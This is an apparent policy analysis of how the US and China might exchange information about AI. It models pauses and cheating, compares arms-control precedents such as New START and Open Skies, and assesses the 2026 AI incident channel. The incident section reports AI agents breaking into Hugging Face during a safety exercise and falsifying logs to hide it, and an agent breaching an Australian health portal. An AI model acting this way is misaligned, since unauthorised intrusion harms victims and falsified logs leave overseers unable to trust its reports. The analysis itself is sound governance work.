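The pause in the example lasts 36 months. If the follower began cheating after month 31.8, the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could catch up. Month 31.8 is therefore the point after which a breakout would be too late to succeed, not the point at which cooperation fails. A fixed end date helps in Gan's pause because the outcome depends on whether a single breakout can succeed in time, although it weakens the repeated exchange described earlier.

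Matched safety research helps by making the pause more valuable. In Gan's simulation, a 36-month pause leaves a 2.3% chance of catastrophe, which falls to 1.6% if the follower does as much safety research as the leader. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10% risk in the game. This raises the payoff from pausing to 2.6, so cheating is less tempting and each state will accept a higher monitoring cost. A window of 5.4 months is then enough. The benefit remains if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by no more than 27%.

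More compute makes the follower much harder to deter. Gan calculates that giving the follower the leader's compute while leaving it six months behind cuts its catch-up time from 12.0 months to 4.4 and multiplies the monitoring needed to deter it by about 2.7. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could at least begin, but by Gan's formula it would end at about month five.

The main example may be too optimistic about whether an agreement with China would last. The follower in that example does its own research only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. By Epoch AI's estimate, China's share of the compute added since 2022 is about 14% of the American share. If Chinese developers used their compute as well as American developers do, their own research would run at about 37% of the American speed. Gan finds that cooperation ends at month 8.0 when the follower is slightly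 slower than that, and at month 2.5 when it is slightly faster.

The agreement is also shorter when the states expect unequal shares of control. A follower that expects only 40% of control after either a pause or a race gains less by cooperating than it would with equal shares, but just as much from a successful breakout. With a 60–40 split, the agreement lasts less than three months, compared with almost 19 months with equal shares.

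All these results concern a follower that cheats. Gan assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to cheating by the leader. But the leader's stock of chips also grows during the pause. If 12 months of full-speed progress from the start of the pause would give the leader a decisive advantage, the extra compute lets it make the same progress in less time later in the pause. The follower's response window then closes before the leader's, and cooperation ends at month 12.4. This date is more relevant to a follower deciding whether to sign.

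If the two states are equal in both compute and capability, a secret programme puts the cheater ahead at once, so an agreement is possible only if a small lead isn't decisive. Gan finds that cooperation never starts if six months of progress would be enough to win, but lasts until month 12.4 if winning takes 12 months of progress.

### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan presents the numbers as an illustration and acknowledges that there is no evidence on how much states value survival and control. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario, and the share of progress due to diffusion, which nobody has measured, follows from them. The structure of the model implies that compute growth shortens the window, but the date on which cooperation ends depends on the chosen payoffs and costs.

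One test uses the scenario behind the model, which is far more dangerous than the game: a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that level of risk, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join a race, so its threat to restart development isn't believable at first. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is safe enough to make the threat believable, but cooperation is then possible only until month 10.4. In a milder version of the scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, a pause is worth so little that cooperation ends almost immediately.

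The model also counts catching up as a lasting gain for the follower, although the follower's lead is only temporary in Gan's own simulation. Even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out all 36 months, the leader restarts from behind and still builds the most powerful AI first, because its own research is so much faster. The response window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example for an attack.

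In the game, the cost of monitoring includes staff and equipment but not the secrets that inspectors might learn, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. If inspections in the example also exposed secrets worth 0.5 to each state, the gain left to cover monitoring would fall from 1.5 to 1.0. The shortest workable window would rise to 10.3 months, and cooperation would end before month six.

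The game also has no false alarms, which would make an agreement harder to keep. It covers one round of decisions at a time, but repetition could help sustain an agreement, as in the monthly exchange, because a state that cheats would also lose the benefits of later rounds.

### From a pause to an exchange of reports

If an agreement only requires states to exchange reports, both keep developing AI, so a state attempting a breakout has to advance faster than a rival that is also advancing. Honest reports give each state warning time, and the value of that warning depends on how long the state has to respond.

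Suppose a rival makes a secret advance and releases the new model nine months later. With reports, a state would learn of the advance after three months instead of at the release. It needs four months to respond, so it would be ready seven months after the advance with reports and 13 months after it without them.

| Response window | Without reports | With reports |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | In time | In time |
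| 10 months | Too late | In time |
| 6 months | Too late | Too late |

Reports make a difference only when the window is between seven and 13 months. If AI development speeds up, the same exchange could go from unnecessary to vital, and later to useless, without either state breaking a rule. The states could delay the point at which it becomes useless by reporting more often or preparing their responses in advance. Cutting the response time from four months to two would make the reports useful for windows as short as five months.

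Here too, monitoring must cost no more than either state gains from the agreement, and this limit is stricter because a state probably gains much less from reports than from a pause that makes catastrophe less likely. If honest exchange and successful cheating were both worth a tenth of what they are in Gan's game, the temptation to cheat would be proportionally the same, but states would pay for only a tenth of the monitoring. Deterrence would then require a window of 69 months. The window would return to 6.9 months only if monitoring cost a tenth as much. States exchanging reports therefore have to rely mostly on cheap checks, such as satellite images and chip makers' records.

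The response to cheating is also weaker in an exchange than in a pause. In a pause, the injured state can restart its programme, but in an exchange it is already developing AI and has no restraint to withdraw. It can stop sending its own reports or prepare for what the cheater is building. It may also be able to speed up, for instance by moving chips from serving customers to research. In the takeoff scenario that Gan uses, even developers at full speed put only half their compute into research.

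Reports alone probably won't slow the race either. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches this conclusion about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six American companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. In Gan's model, the audits can reduce risk by encouraging safety work, but each company still gains as much as before from moving faster. The model describes companies competing for a commercial prize, but the same reasoning applies to states that know more about each other and remain free to race.

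Reports that reveal the leader's methods could shorten the time it has to respond, which the exchange is meant to protect. When the follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up, the simplified formula implies that 10% faster diffusion cuts the catch-up time by about 0.6 months.

### Hearing that a rival has stopped

A state might also be willing to stop a dangerous line of development if it knew that its rival would soon learn this from its reports and stop too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study this case in *Racing to Ruin*. Two identical firms, which they suggest could also stand for the United States and China, develop a technology until each decides to stop for good. Pushing the technology further risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk is gone and each keeps what it has built.

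If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the danger of the next step outweighs what a firm would gain from it even if its rival stood still. A firm can safely stop there because it knows the other will see that it has stopped and will stop too.

Delay can undo this. The paper assumes that news of a stop arrives after a random lag. Until it arrives, the firm that stopped loses ground and still faces the risk its rival creates. If the average lag is too long, racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium, though in others both firms stop. If the lag is short enough, both stop in every equilibrium. They may still overshoot the safe point, because each would like to stop second. That advantage lasts only until the news arrives, so the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in line with the lag.

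In one worked example, the firms can tolerate an average lag of 15 periods in receiving news, even though a race would on average end in disaster after one period. A safe stop is worth 10 and a race only about 1.2, so even a small chance that the rival will respond in time is worth taking. If the firms had less to gain from a safe stop, they would need to receive news sooner.

That example assumes that each firm knows the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm fear that its rival may be a type that never stops, whatever it learns. If trust is low enough, both firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. At intermediate levels, they may stop together or race.

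Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can then keep both firms from stopping. A firm that is supposed to stop on an agreed date can carry on until it sees that its rival has stopped, and it loses less by waiting if the news arrives sooner. In one example, each firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If the news takes more than 2.3 periods to arrive on average, the firms can still agree to stop together, because waiting for proof would be too dangerous. If the average lag is between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods, both wait for proof and neither stops. If it is below about 0.6 periods, a firm is willing to stop first because a rational rival will follow quickly.

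These results concern how long it takes to see that a rival has stopped, not how long it takes to detect cheating. They also depend on stopping being permanent, whereas a government can restart a paused programme. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could restart, threats to restart could support earlier stops as well as longer races.

The danger of waiting for proof is still a reason to fix reporting dates in advance. In the model, a state that hears nothing can't tell whether its rival is continuing or has stopped and the news hasn't arrived. If both states must report on the same day, agreed in advance, that they have halted a programme, a missing report is a warning, and a state that is waiting for the other to go first can't claim that news of its own halt is slow to arrive.

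## How earlier exchanges between unequal rivals held or failed

India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear sites every 1 January since 1992, even though they have fought during that time. The United States and Russia shared far more information about their nuclear weapons, but that exchange broke down after 12 years. These two cases and three others are among the closest precedents for an exchange of information on AI.

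### Missiles and warheads under New START

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in 2010. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018) describes the shared database in which the two governments recorded the number, location and technical features of these weapons. They updated it every six months and sent notices in between, for instance when a heavy bomber left its home country for more than 24 hours. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports 1,800 notices in the treaty's first year. By February 2023 the total had passed 25,000.

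The United States and Russia had nearly equal nuclear forces. In March 2012 the State Department listed 1,737 American warheads and 1,492 Russian ones, with a similar American lead in launchers and bombers.

Each side used satellites to check part of the data and inspectors to check the rest. Each could make 18 visits a year, including up to ten to bases with deployed weapons, and both made all 18 in the first year. According to the Arms Control Association, inspectors could confirm the number of warheads on a missile picked at random. If one missile in ten carried more warheads than its owner had declared, and inspectors checked one missile on each of ten visits a year, they would have a 65% chance of finding at least one false entry within a year and an 88% chance within two.

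New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022 Russia refused to readmit American inspectors, complaining that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), he said Russia couldn't allow Americans into its nuclear sites while the United States and its allies openly sought its defeat in Ukraine.

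The State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) says Russia sent no treaty data or notices after 28 February 2023. The United States stopped sending its half-yearly data in March and its notices in June. Both governments said they would still respect the treaty's limits. In WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*, Rose Gottemoeller, the treaty's chief American negotiator, says the United States can use its own intelligence to tell whether Russia is keeping that promise. But intelligence agencies can't open a missile and count the warheads inside, as inspectors could.

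New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year, but the Trump administration wanted a new agreement that included China. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said a treaty with only one nuclear power was no longer appropriate.

On the day the treaty expired, the American and Russian militaries agreed to restore a high-level dialogue that had been suspended since 2021. But in August the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was still no dialogue on arms control. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" (*Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026)). The American, Russian and Chinese presidents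 met in November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement set out no steps for managing those risks or limiting arsenals.

### Nuclear sites in India and Pakistan

After Israel bombed a nuclear reactor in Iraq in 1981, Pakistan received intelligence reports that India might attack Pakistani uranium enrichment plants, and it threatened to strike Indian nuclear sites in return. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024) describes how this fear led to a spoken promise in 1985 and a signed agreement in 1988. The agreement bars each state from attacking the other's nuclear sites and requires each to provide the latitude and longitude of its own sites every January.

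Mehmood cites estimates of 172 nuclear warheads for India and 170 for Pakistan. The two countries are far less equal by most other measures. India has 22 working power reactors to Pakistan's six, and a much larger army and economy.

Nobody checks the lists of nuclear facilities that India and Pakistan exchange under their non-attack agreement. During the negotiations, Pakistan wanted a clause on regular contacts to help carry out the agreement, but dropped it because India feared that Pakistan would use it to introduce inspections. NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* says it is unclear which facilities the states have to declare, and that each has questioned whether the other's list is complete. In a 2017 article for the Carnegie Endowment, Toby Dalton says it is almost certain that neither state declares the sites where it stores and operates nuclear weapons.

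The promise not to attack gives each state a reason to list its sites, because a rival can't deliberately avoid a site it doesn't know about. If Dalton is right, both states value the secrecy of their weapons sites more than this protection. States exchanging the locations of AI data centres could also promise not to attack or sabotage them, but they might still leave out the most sensitive ones.

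The exchange has continued through every crisis so far. Diplomats handed over the lists on 1 January 2002, while both armies were massing on the border. In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days with missiles, drones and aircraft, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. The next exchange, the 35th in a row, took place on schedule in January 2026. India's foreign minister later told parliament that the two countries were still exchanging the lists, notifying each other of missile tests and holding talks between their military operations chiefs, according to Zee News' *India-Pakistan maintain functional ties through DGMO talks, nuclear data exchange* (2026).

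India did suspend a different agreement. The day after the killings, it put the Indus Waters Treaty on hold and said it would remain so until Pakistan ended what India calls its support for cross-border terrorism (Khan, 2026, *The river in between*). Pakistan denies involvement in the attack. Because Pakistan lies downstream on the Indus, suspending the treaty puts far more pressure on it than on India. Suspending the exchange of lists would have given India no such advantage, since both countries have nuclear sites to protect.

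An exchange can last without being very useful. Critics call the lists symbolic because satellites now reveal much of what they contain. Mehmood disagrees, arguing that the yearly handover lets each government reassure the other when most other contact has stopped. He also presumes, without documenting it, that both armies mark the listed sites as places their weapons must not hit.

### Open Skies

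More than 30 states in North America, Europe and the former Soviet Union joined the Open Skies Treaty, which took effect in 2002. Each member let the others fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over its whole territory at short notice, and members exchanged the photographs. They made more than 1,500 such flights before the United States left.

The exchange was almost self-checking because it didn't rely on reports that the observed state could falsify. That state's experts examined the aircraft and cameras beforehand and joined the flight. The cameras could show details as small as 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck, and any member could get copies of the pictures.

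The Open Skies Treaty required the United States and Russia each to accept up to 42 flights a year, with Belarus sharing Russia's total. Despite these equal quotas, the United States made far more flights over Russia than Russia made over the United States. But it learned less from them than its allies did, because it also had excellent spy satellites. Smaller European states without such satellites probably gained most. They received pictures that they could show to one another, while the United States often keeps its satellite images secret.

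Russia gradually restricted observation flights under the Open Skies Treaty. It limited flights over Kaliningrad, its heavily armed territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. It also barred flights within ten kilometres of its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia. The treaty let members bar flights that close to a non-member's border, and Russia claimed that these two breakaway regions of Georgia were independent countries. Most other members considered them part of Georgia, which had joined the treaty.

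The United States left the treaty in November 2020, citing these restrictions and accusing Russia of using its own flights to study American infrastructure for possible attacks. Russia asked the remaining members to promise not to share their pictures with the United States. It didn't get the guarantees it wanted, and left in December 2021. The other members remain, but can no longer fly over Russia.

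### Yearly reports on biology

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Since 1987 its members have sent each other yearly reports on matters such as high-security laboratories, defence research, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease. Their capabilities are very unequal. The United States has a large biodefence programme, while many members have no high-security laboratory.

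About four in ten members of the convention sent no report in 2024, one of the best years on record. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) counts 113 reports that year, when the convention had almost 190 members, and 106 in 2023. In 2025, 101 states had reported by 11 August.

The reports also contain too little detail to judge whether a state is obeying the ban. *BWC confidence-building measures*, which draws on interviews with 53 experts, cites a lack of analysis and doubts about the reports' accuracy as further problems. The Soviet Union took part in the first rounds while running a huge secret weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

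Members could get more reports by simplifying the forms, but each report might then be less useful. Japan has promoted a compromise in which a state starts with the forms it can complete and adds the rest later. Preparing a report also helps the state itself, because ministries that rarely talk to each other have to find out what their country's laboratories are doing.

Disputes over procedure have slowed work on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). At the members' meeting in December 2025, delegates couldn't agree on a programme of work, and the meeting dealt only with procedure. About a dozen delegations spoke, and none explicitly supported Russia's position (CBW Events, 2025). A working group considering changes to the reports that states submit under the convention was still negotiating in August 2026, with a December deadline (CBW Events, *Picking up pace at the Ninth Session of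 the BWC Working Group*, 2026). States can keep sending the reports because the reporting doesn't depend on these meetings.

### China's nuclear secrecy and the military telephone lines

China and the United States have never regularly exchanged nuclear figures. Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads and the American and Russian ones at more than 5,000 each. China's foreign ministry said in February 2026 that it would be unfair to ask China to join disarmament talks because its forces and those of the United States were "not on the same level at all". China has long wanted the United States and Russia to make deep cuts first. Trump said in November that China would stop its build-up only if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons.

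Secrecy also protects a small arsenal. If an attack destroyed 95% of the weapons whose locations the attacker knew, a state with 5,000 such weapons would have 250 left and one with 600 would have 30. Chinese officials argue that openness about intentions matters more than openness about numbers, and cite China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. But a rival can't check that promise by counting warheads, and it may worry more about a growing arsenal if it doesn't know the arsenal's size.

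The United States and China met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023. China then declined to follow up, and in July 2024 it publicly suspended the talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. According to the Arms Control Association, officials have met quietly in 2026 to discuss American claims that China has resumed nuclear testing. In his remarks before the three-way summit in November, Xi didn't repeat the demand that the larger nuclear powers cut their arsenals first, which may leave more room for talks.

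Military contacts between the United States and China have been unreliable too, even though a phone call reveals much less than a list of weapons. The two defence ministries have had a direct telephone link since 2008. China cancelled several military dialogues in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The two presidents agreed to restore military contacts that November, and senior commanders spoke in September 2024 even though the nuclear talks were suspended.

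Many American officials see these hotlines as a way to keep an accident from becoming a war. Some Chinese strategists worry that the hotlines make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate near China. If so, the stronger side gains more from a working hotline, and the weaker side has less reason to keep it open.

### The cases side by side

| Case | What the states exchanged | How unequal they were | How they checked | How long it lasted | What strained or ended it |
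|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START | Half-yearly data and about five notices a day | Nearly equal | Satellites, and up to 18 inspections a year by each side | Data for 12 years, inspections for nine | War in Ukraine, then the American demand to include China |
| India–Pakistan lists | Coordinates of nuclear sites | Similar in warheads, very unequal otherwise | No agreed checks | Since 1992 | Doubts that the lists are complete |
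| Open Skies | Aerial photographs | Same rules, but much better American satellites | Joint flights and shared pictures | 18 years with the United States, 19 with Russia | Limits on Russian routes, then the American exit |
| Biological weapons reports | Yearly forms on laboratories and outbreaks | Extremely unequal | None | Since 1987 | Missing reports and little detail |
| US–China talks and telephone lines | A round of nuclear talks, and military calls | China has about an eighth as many warheads | None | On and off since 2008 | Taiwan and the balloon |

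### Equality, cheap checks and insulation

The five cases mostly count against the idea that equality makes exchanges last. New START should then have been the most durable, because the United States and Russia had similar arsenals, but they stopped reporting. The biological weapons reports have continued for almost four decades among very unequal states. The exchange between India and Pakistan fits the idea if equality is measured in warheads, but not if it is measured by the size of their armies or economies.

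Inequality helps explain why some exchanges never start. China cites the gap between its nuclear arsenal and those of the United States and Russia as its reason for staying out of disarmament talks. But equality between two states can also stop being enough to sustain an agreement. American officials turned against a treaty with Russia alone partly because China's arsenal was growing. Two states that agree to exchange information on AI could face the same objection if a third catches up.

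Ease of checking is no better at explaining how long an exchange lasts. The two exchanges that have run without a break, the lists shared by India and Pakistan and the biological weapons reports, have no agreed checks. New START had the most thorough checks and broke down. The United States and Russia both left Open Skies, even though it made false reports almost impossible.

One reason may be how much each state relied on what it was told. India loses little if Pakistan leaves a site off its list, but the United States might have to change its own forces if Russia hid 500 extra warheads. States can tolerate unchecked reports when they don't base important decisions on them, but such an exchange wouldn't do much to protect a state from a secret advance in AI. New START's inspections also stopped almost three years before its data exchange did, and Putin objected to the inspections on security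 grounds, as Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict.

Poor insulation from other disputes is the explanation that best fits the interruptions. Russia stopped its reports over Ukraine, and China stopped talks and calls over Taiwan and the balloon incident. But it is hard to judge in advance how well an agreement is insulated. New START inspections continued after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, even though the United States cut back other military cooperation with Russia. The treaty was just as insulated in 2023, but the dispute had become much bigger. Poor insulation also doesn't fully explain why the United States left Open Skies or let New START expire, because Washington had objections to the agreements themselves.

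It may be more useful to compare how much each side would suffer if the exchange stopped. The Indian and Pakistani lists give neither state much leverage because both benefit in much the same way. The United States seems to want nuclear talks more than China does, so China can suspend them with little harm to itself. In the earlier numerical example of cheating, the leader gained less from the exchange, but with nuclear weapons the weaker state has been the reluctant one. Anyone designing an agreement therefore can't assume that the follower will always want the exchange more.

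Five cases can't settle which explanation is right, because they differ in many ways at once and several of the breakdowns had more than one cause. They do show that near-equality and thorough inspections are not enough to keep an exchange going.

### Early signs of failure

New START didn't fail suddenly. Trouble built up over five years:

- 2018: Russia disputes how the United States counts converted weapons
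- March 2020: inspections stop
- August 2022: Russia refuses to let inspectors return
- November 2022: Russia postpones a meeting of the treaty's joint commission
- February 2023: Russia stops sending data and notices

The 2018 dispute was over which US launchers and bombers counted towards the limits. The United States had converted 56 submarine missile launchers and 41 B-52H bombers so that they no longer counted. Russia didn't accept all the conversions and said the United States was 101 launchers and bombers over the limit, according to *The New START Treaty* (2026) by the state-owned outlet Sputnik. Open Skies members similarly disagreed about what counted as a border. Such disputes alone are weak evidence that an exchange will fail, because India and Pakistan have doubted each other's lists for decades and kept exchanging them.

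Gaps in coverage can cause similar complaints. In October 2026 a Pakistani nuclear adviser said India gives no advance notice of its submarine-launched missile tests (Arab News, *Pakistan nuclear adviser warns India may be moving toward first-strike posture*, 2026). As India builds more of these missiles, it can send every notice it has agreed to send and still leave Pakistan less informed. An AI agreement that covered only pre-training would have the same problem.

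A pause in checking is more serious, even if it begins for a harmless reason. The pandemic gave both sides a good reason to stop inspections in 2020, but New START set no date for resuming them. By the time travel was possible again, Russia and the United States were on opposite sides of a war. An AI agreement could require remote checks during any pause, or set a date by which the states must either resume visits or meet to explain why they haven't.

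Reports can become less informative while the exchange appears healthy. The number of biological weapons reports has been rising, but that number does not measure how much each one reveals. Russia's limits on Open Skies flights reduced what the other members could see, even though the flights continued. The parties should therefore track how many items are late, blank or unchanged from the last report, as well as how many reports arrive.

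The more often reports are due, the sooner a missing one is noticed. With five notices a day under New START, a week of silence would have stood out. India and Pakistan report to each other every January, so if one lost interest in February, the other might not know until the following January. An emergency telephone line is silent most of the time, so silence on it means even less. Regular test calls can show that the line works, but not that anyone will answer in a crisis.

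Once a state openly uses the exchange as leverage in another dispute, there may be little time left to save it. Russia stopped sending notices under New START within about a week of suspending the treaty. China had held back from further nuclear talks for months before it announced their suspension in July 2024. A refusal to set the next meeting date is therefore a more useful warning than the announcement that follows.

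### Where AI is different

Governments own nuclear missiles and know where they are, but they depend on private companies for most facts about AI. The reports exchanged under the Biological Weapons Convention are a better comparison, since they cover some private laboratories and vaccine plants. Many governments still don't submit these reports, almost four decades after the exchange began. The United States and China have much more capacity to collect information than most members of the convention, but their AI companies have more to lose if a rival sees that information.

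AI changes much faster than nuclear arsenals. The United States still relies on the Minuteman III missile, which entered service in 1970, and a six-month-old count of such missiles is still nearly right. If a state's compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes in modelling a pause, a declared total will be half the true figure six months later. An AI exchange would need more frequent reports than the half-yearly ones under New START, or notices of large changes between reports.

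AI models are also harder to count than missile launchers, which are large, stay in service for decades and can carry identification numbers. A developer can copy a model onto another computer without leaving anything for a satellite to see. Bacteria pose a similar problem because a laboratory can grow a large stock from a tiny sample, so the biological weapons reports cover laboratories and activities instead of quantities. States could likewise report data centres and training runs instead of copies of models. But a vaccine plant can also support a weapons programme, and a correct list of plants or data centres wouldn't reveal what happened inside them.

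## Judging the US–China incident channel of 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. This is a smaller first step than a list of data centres. The two countries had been working towards it, on and off, for almost three years.

### From Woodside to Washington

President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line for AI, and the two governments agreed to begin talks.

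The talks opened in Switzerland in 2024 and went badly. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to restrict a capability as "a trap". They had some reason to, since the United States had begun to restrict sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and now wanted to discuss the dangers of AI built with those chips.

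In Peru in November 2024, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but it showed little interest. The administration changed its mind in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company restricted access to it. Before Trump's visit to Beijing that May, officials quietly explored reviving the emergency channel. Even then, Aalok Mehta, director of the Wadhwani AI Center, saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI.

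Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worked on the channel with Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington in September, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The White House announced the agreement on 25 September, and China confirmed it the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements:

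| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agreed to establish them |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference matters little as long as Trump uses the term for all AI. But many researchers use it only for AI far more capable than people, and under that definition no incident so far would count. The two governments should write down which systems the term covers.

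Neither government mentioned compute or training runs in these passages, and Trump ruled out sharing much more. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at one to two years, well above Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months.

On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest description of the plan so far. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology. They would also have a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The arrangement therefore covers accident notices and some safety methods, two of the six kinds of fact that states could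 exchange, but not test results.

### The chip rule and the Shenzhen meeting

Six days after Bessent's speech, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad. Earlier controls covered chip shipments. The new rule also covers remote access, in which a company rents chips in another country and uses them over the internet.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is the computing power of about 750 H100s (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). At the speeds used earlier in these calculations, 750 H100s would need more than ten years for a training run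 of 10^26 FLOP, so the rule also affects runs far smaller than the largest ones.

Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting work between linked data centres. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if the owner starts using them for Chinese customers. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Chips for most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence.

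The rule could affect a large part of China's AI industry. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that rented chips abroad could provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later.

Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must identify their customers, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). This gives the United States information that it might otherwise have sought from China, so American officials would learn less from a Chinese declaration of rented compute. As renting gets harder, smuggled chips become more valuable to China, which gives it a stronger reason to leave them out of any declaration.

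Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the rule came out. Xi called for closer communication and coordination on the safety risks of AI and said AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Trump told the wider summit that he opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI.

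BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) made the meeting sound more productive, but it rests on an interview in which Trump said the two leaders thought minimum guardrails were a good idea and added, "we didn't get into the definition". The next day he spoke of "joint guardrails", and the White House did not answer a request for details (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). The leaders could think guardrails were a good idea without agreeing to adopt any, so the claim of an agreement should be dropped until the governments publish a text.

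On 20 November, Bessent reported a more specific result, that both presidents had agreed no major military operation should be launched without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes further than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but it is a promise about how to use AI and doesn't require either side to report anything.

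On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the two governments had yet to settle the details of the incident channel. They were expected to have another chance in December, when Trump and Xi planned to attend the G20 summit in Miami.

### What would count as an incident

The best-known AI incident of 2026 shows how much the governments still have to decide. In July, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models for others to download. They did so during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their activity, according to a Reuters account cited by VOA. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data.

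Experts who spoke to VOA proposed different triggers for a notice. Triolo suggested that one likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, for example when an accidental AI attack shuts down a hospital. The choice between these triggers decides which incidents each side would hear about:

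| Incident | Unauthorised access in either country | Serious physical or economic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Notice | Probably no notice |
| Breach of the Australian health portal | No notice | Probably no notice |
| American agent accidentally shuts down a Chinese hospital | Notice | Notice |

The wider trigger would produce many more notices, some about accidents that affected only the sender's country. The narrower trigger might miss an early warning. An agent that steals data from an American company one month could do the same to a Chinese bank the next, so China would want to know how it got into the American company.

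The governments also have to decide when the reporting deadline starts to run. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the Hugging Face attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI found out only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. If the victim had been a Chinese company, the Chinese government could have known about the attack for days before anyone in Washington had something to report, and the first message on the channel would then have been a question from China.

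A duty to reply may therefore matter more than a duty to notify. Suppose an AI agent from an American company shuts down a hospital in Shanghai, and Chinese officials think there is a 30% chance that the US government did it on purpose. They expect Washington to reply with a denial within a day in 90% of accidents and 60% of deliberate attacks. In 1,000 such cases, Washington would stay silent after 120 deliberate attacks and 70 accidents, so silence would raise their estimate from 30% to 63%. A denial would lower it only to 22%, because a guilty government can also deny an attack.

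Practical help would be more convincing. If the United States would help stop the agent within a day in 90% of accidents but only 10% of deliberate attacks, receiving that help would lower the suspicion to about 5%. The governments could agree to acknowledge a question within an hour and to provide a contact at the company involved as soon as they identify it. They could leave the explanation until later, since OpenAI needed a week to work out what had happened.

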